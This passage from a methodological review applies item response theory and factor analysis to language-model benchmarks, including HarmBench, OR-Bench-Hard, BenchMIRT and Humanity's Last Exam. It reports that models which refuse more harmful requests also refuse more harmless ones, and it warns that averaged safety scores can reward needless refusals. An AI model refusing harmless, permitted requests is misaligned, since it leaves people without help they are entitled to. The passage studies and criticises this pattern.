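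A random split that puts related language models on both sides can also inflate the held-out gains, because an ability that only separates one model family from the others will improve the predictions.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

The main analysis in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* starts from eight separately estimated abilities, one per benchmark, and uses factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that reproduce their correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

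The researchers chose three abilities. The comparative fit index, which measures improvement over a model with no correlations, rose from 0.88 with two factors to 0.97 with three, passing the usual threshold of 0.95. One version of parallel analysis also supported three factors, but another supported two. RMSEA, a measure of absolute misfit, never met its usual standard. The researchers conclude that at least two abilities are well supported, but that they can't tell whether there is a third.

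It names the three factors after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the replies were scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity measure, trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

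Refusal strictness is the best-supported ability. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answers to harmless requests. Language models that refuse harmful requests more often thus tend to refuse harmless ones more often too. Truthfulness and refusal strictness are almost uncorrelated (0.01).

The contextual-harm factor is more doubtful. It rests on two benchmarks whose abilities correlate at 0.58, and these are the only two scored by matching phrases. One of them, AdvBench, consists of harmful requests, as HarmBench does, so one would expect it to belong to the refusal factor. Perhaps the contextual-harm factor partly reflects which language models phrase their refusals in the expected words. Rescoring the AdvBench replies with a language-model judge would test this.

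Even two abilities make an average of safety scores hard to interpret, because a language model that refuses more requests of every kind gains on HarmBench and loses on OR-Bench-Hard, and the two changes partly cancel. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging all eight benchmarks, 25 random items reproduced the ranking of language models better, with a rank correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.65. But the reversed average measures strictness rather than safety, because it rewards needless refusals.

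### BenchMIRT: reasoning and safety

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, fitted BenchMIRT to a wider mixture of benchmarks. The data cover 100 open-weight language models (whose parameters anyone can download) and more than 34,000 items. Six of the 16 benchmarks measure general reasoning, and the other ten come from the safety suite for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure.

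Ai2 found two dominant dimensions, which it calls general reasoning and safety. Both reappeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the starting values. Other language models or benchmarks might still give different dimensions. The table shows how each benchmark's scores correlate with the two dimensions.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | General reasoning | "Safety" |
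|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| BBH | reasoning | 0.94 | −0.20 |
| GPQA | reasoning | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| IFEval | reasoning | 0.72 | −0.34 |
| MATH | reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| MuSR | reasoning | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| JailbreakTrigger | safety | 0.27 | −0.91 |
| WildJailbreak | safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| HarmBench | safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| Do-Anything-Now | safety | 0.20 | −0.88 |
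| WildGuardTest | safety | 0.40 | −0.87 |
| StrongReject | safety | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| XSTest | safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | safety | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| BBQ | safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The last column has minus signs because its axis runs from safe to unsafe, while the safety suite gives higher scores for safer behaviour. The direction of the axis is arbitrary. WMDP, for example, tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and a language model scores well by refusing or failing to answer.

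The most informative results are for BBQ and WMDP. BBQ tests for social stereotypes. One question, for example, is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. Answering requires keeping track of who did what, and BBQ scores correlate at 0.85 with general reasoning but hardly at all with the safety axis. A low score may therefore reflect poor reading more than prejudice. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge, and its scores correlate at −0.89 with general reasoning because more capable language models know more of this material. An average that includes WMDP will tend to rate weak language models as safer, regardless of what their developers did about safety.

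BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of withheld answers, compared with 70% for a baseline that used only each language model's overall score on the benchmark. This comparison can't show that two abilities predict answers better than one, because the baseline doesn't account for how hard each item is. If every language model solved the same half of a benchmark and failed the other half, the baseline would be right half the time, while a response model with one ability would be right every time. A one-ability 2PL fitted to the same answers would be a better test of whether the second ability helps.

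The plain average score predicted how language models would rank on randomly withheld items slightly better than BenchMIRT did. This is unsurprising because the average over some of a benchmark's items directly estimates the average over the others. BenchMIRT's ability estimates give more weight to discriminating items, whereas the withheld score does not.

Ai2 notes that all 100 language models date from March 2025 or earlier, and that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions. The data include ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, so safety and reasoning were the dimensions most likely to appear.

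### Inside HarmBench

An audit of a single benchmark can show whether its score mixes several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examines HarmBench results for 81 language models on 398 items. The items are direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. The researchers withheld a random fifth of the answers five times and compared the average loss on the withheld answers.

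| Response model | Abilities | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 |
| 2PL, free weights | 2 | 0.287 |
| 2PL, free weights | 3 to 10 | 0.282–0.285 |
| Rasch, one ability per kind of request | 3 | 0.263 |
| 2PL, one ability per kind of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, one ability per subject | 7 | 0.255 |

The one-ability 2PL should not serve as the baseline, because its fitting procedure evidently failed. The 2PL contains the Rasch model as a special case, so its best fit must match the training answers at least as well. But the reported AIC values imply a training log-likelihood of about −12,000 for the 2PL and −8,100 for the Rasch model. The drop in loss from 0.470 to 0.287 therefore exaggerates the value of a second ability. The two Rasch versions are a better comparison, and their loss fell from 0.330 to 0.263 when each kind of request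 had its own ability.

One ability is therefore too few, but the free fits do not show what the others are, because their axes can rotate and the loss hardly changes from two abilities to ten. The fits with preset abilities are easier to interpret, and they also predict better. A free fit with three abilities could reproduce the preset fit, so its higher loss must come from estimating too many weights from 81 language models. So the number of abilities at which free fits stop improving depends on the amount of data as well as on how many abilities there are.

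Among the preset abilities, direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates at only 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with contextual ones. The researchers suggest that a language model's success on copyright items depends mostly on what it memorised in training, since a model that never learned a song's lyrics can't reproduce them. BenchMIRT found the same division in different data, where copyright items aligned much less with its safety axis than the rest of HarmBench did, so the copyright ability is one of the better-supported findings. Without the copyright items, separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still lowered the loss, but only from 0.293 to 0.278.

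Leaving out an ability can also make developers appear to differ. Among language models of equal ability, 13 items favoured either OpenAI's or Anthropic's models when the researchers used a single refusal ability, but only one did when they used a separate ability for each kind of request. The researchers caution that the separate abilities might be absorbing real differences between the two companies.

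### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions under eight subject headings, and leaderboards often report a score for each subject. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested whether the subjects reflect separate abilities, using 29 language models' answers to 428 text-only multiple-choice questions.

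A sample of 29 language models can be too small to reveal real differences, so the researchers simulated 29 models with a single ability, and others with separate but correlated abilities for groups of subjects. The simulations show what each statistic looks like when there is only one ability, and how often it would detect subject abilities that correlate at 0.8.

| Statistic | Real data | Average with one ability | Detection rate at 0.8 |
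|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the leading components explained by subject | 0.035 | 0.031 | 79% |
| Extra similarity of items within a subject (Cohen's d) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 55–72% |
| Median correlation between accuracies in two subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | 26–31% |
| Lowest correlation between subject ability and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 17–21% |

Three of the four statistics are consistent with one ability. The simulation shows that noise alone would produce the 0.81 correlation between subject ability and overall ability, so this correlation is not evidence of a small separate skill.

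The correlation between subject accuracies, 0.43, doesn't fit a single ability. Only 0.6% of the simulations with one ability gave a value that low, and the result would remain significant after allowing for four tests. A value of 0.43 is typical when subject abilities correlate at 0.5 or 0.6. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.5, the first statistic always detected the subjects, and it did not detect them in the real data.

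This could be due to an ability that cuts across the subjects, such as recall as opposed to calculation, or to most of the language models having similar abilities. The middle 80% of the models span only 0.88 units of ability, though a few lie far outside that range. The simulations drew abilities from a normal distribution with the same overall spread, which would put typical models further apart. Models that are close together can easily change rank from one subject to the next, even if they differ in only one ability.

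Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject scores don't support claims about distinct capabilities. That conclusion is reasonable for these questions, but the results are weaker evidence about subject knowledge in general. The benchmark's developers kept only questions that the language models of the time could not reliably answer, and average accuracy in this study was 17%. If many correct answers were lucky guesses, differences in subject knowledge would be hard to see.

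### Evidence for a general factor

Research on ordinary capability benchmarks has mostly found strong correlations between tasks. Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for common factors in tables of scores, and Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Krumdick and colleagues cite all three as evidence that a small number of factors, though not necessarily a single general one, explains most of the differences between language models.

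Krumdick and colleagues' own data support a general factor more directly. Across 65 language models and 163 tasks, one component explained almost 70% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported up to three components. This result is separate from the general ability in their response model, which can't count as evidence because they built it into the model.

They also varied d in a version without the built-in general ability. Two abilities predicted well when there were few tasks and few answers, but when there were many of both, two did poorly and larger numbers did better. The best d for prediction therefore changed with the amount of data, although the language models stayed the same.

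Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare language models over time. A strong general factor makes such an index a useful summary, but there may also be smaller abilities that matter for a particular job.

### Do the results conflict?

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. The six reasoning benchmarks in BenchMIRT all correlate at 0.67 or more with one axis, so an analyst who had only those would probably report a general factor, as Krumdick and colleagues did. Including jailbreak tests for the same 100 language models adds a second dimension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* has no reasoning benchmarks, so it couldn't have found a reasoning ability.

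The eight-benchmark study and BenchMIRT seem to really disagree about harmless requests. In the eight-benchmark study, answering them is at the opposite end of the same axis as strict refusal. In BenchMIRT, the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak are grouped mainly with general reasoning. Both could be right if success requires a willingness to answer and enough understanding to see that the request is harmless. Without reasoning benchmarks in the data, only willingness would have an obvious axis. Fitting the item response model to the same language models' results on both sets of benchmarks would settle the question.

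Mathematics is a good candidate for a further ability. MATH correlates at 0.70 with BenchMIRT's reasoning axis and −0.41 with its safety axis. If the axes are uncorrelated, together they explain about 0.70² + 0.41² = 66% of the variance in MATH scores. Some of the remaining variance is noise, but Krumdick and colleagues' extra abilities also helped most on MATH.

The number of abilities the data appear to show also depends on the range of language models in the sample. Suppose skill in mathematics is G + M and skill in law is G + L, where G stands for everything that scale improves, and M and L are independent with a variance of 1. In a sample of tiny to very large language models, G might have a variance of 4. The two skills then correlate at 4/5 = 0.8, and one component explains 90% of their variance. Among language models of similar size, G might have a variance of 0.5. The correlation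 then falls to 0.33 and the component's share to 67%, even though both skills depend on G in the same way as before.

Krumdick and colleagues' sample includes models ranging from half a billion parameters to the large commercial systems of several companies, and this wide range favours a strong general factor. A buyer choosing among five leading models faces a much narrower range, where the smaller abilities could matter more.

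Zhou and colleagues object to extracted factors because they depend strongly on the language models and benchmarks in the sample. They instead fix the scales in advance, using 18 rubrics that each rate how much of one thing an item demands, from 0 to 5 or more. A classic puzzle about a character's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model's ability on a scale then depends on the demands it can meet, not on which other language models took the test. The drawback is that people, rather than the data, determine what the scales are and how many there are.

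### Correlations across language models and mechanisms inside one

A factor describes how language models differ from one another, and it need not correspond to anything inside a single model. In the example above, mathematics and law could depend on separate parts of the network. They would still correlate at 0.8 across the wide sample, because developers who use more computation and more data improve both. Further training on mathematics alone could then raise M and leave law unchanged, even though a reader might expect from the correlation that law would improve too.

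A skill can be important without appearing as a factor. Most items may require reading English, but if all the language models in the sample read it equally well, that skill produces no correlations between items. Items that every language model passes drop out of the analysis.

Separate factors are equally weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Language models might use the same internal process to refuse copyright requests and weapons requests, but the results would still show two factors if developers differed in how much they trained that process on each kind of request. A difference in scoring method could also produce two factors without any difference in behaviour.

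Evidence about mechanisms has to come from changing something and measuring which abilities change with it. Zhou and colleagues came closer to this by comparing language models within three families. Scores on their knowledge scales depended mostly on model size, while scores for logical and quantitative reasoning rose in models trained to reason at length before answering. This suggests that knowledge and reasoning can improve separately, even if they correlate strongly across a leaderboard. But the study compared finished models, which may have differed in other ways.

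A cleaner experiment would change one language model at a time. For example, the system prompt that asked for maximum caution raised estimated ability on HarmBench. Using the same prompt on OR-Bench-Hard would show whether making a language model refuse more harmful requests also makes it refuse more harmless ones, or whether the negative correlation mainly reflects differences in how developers train their models.
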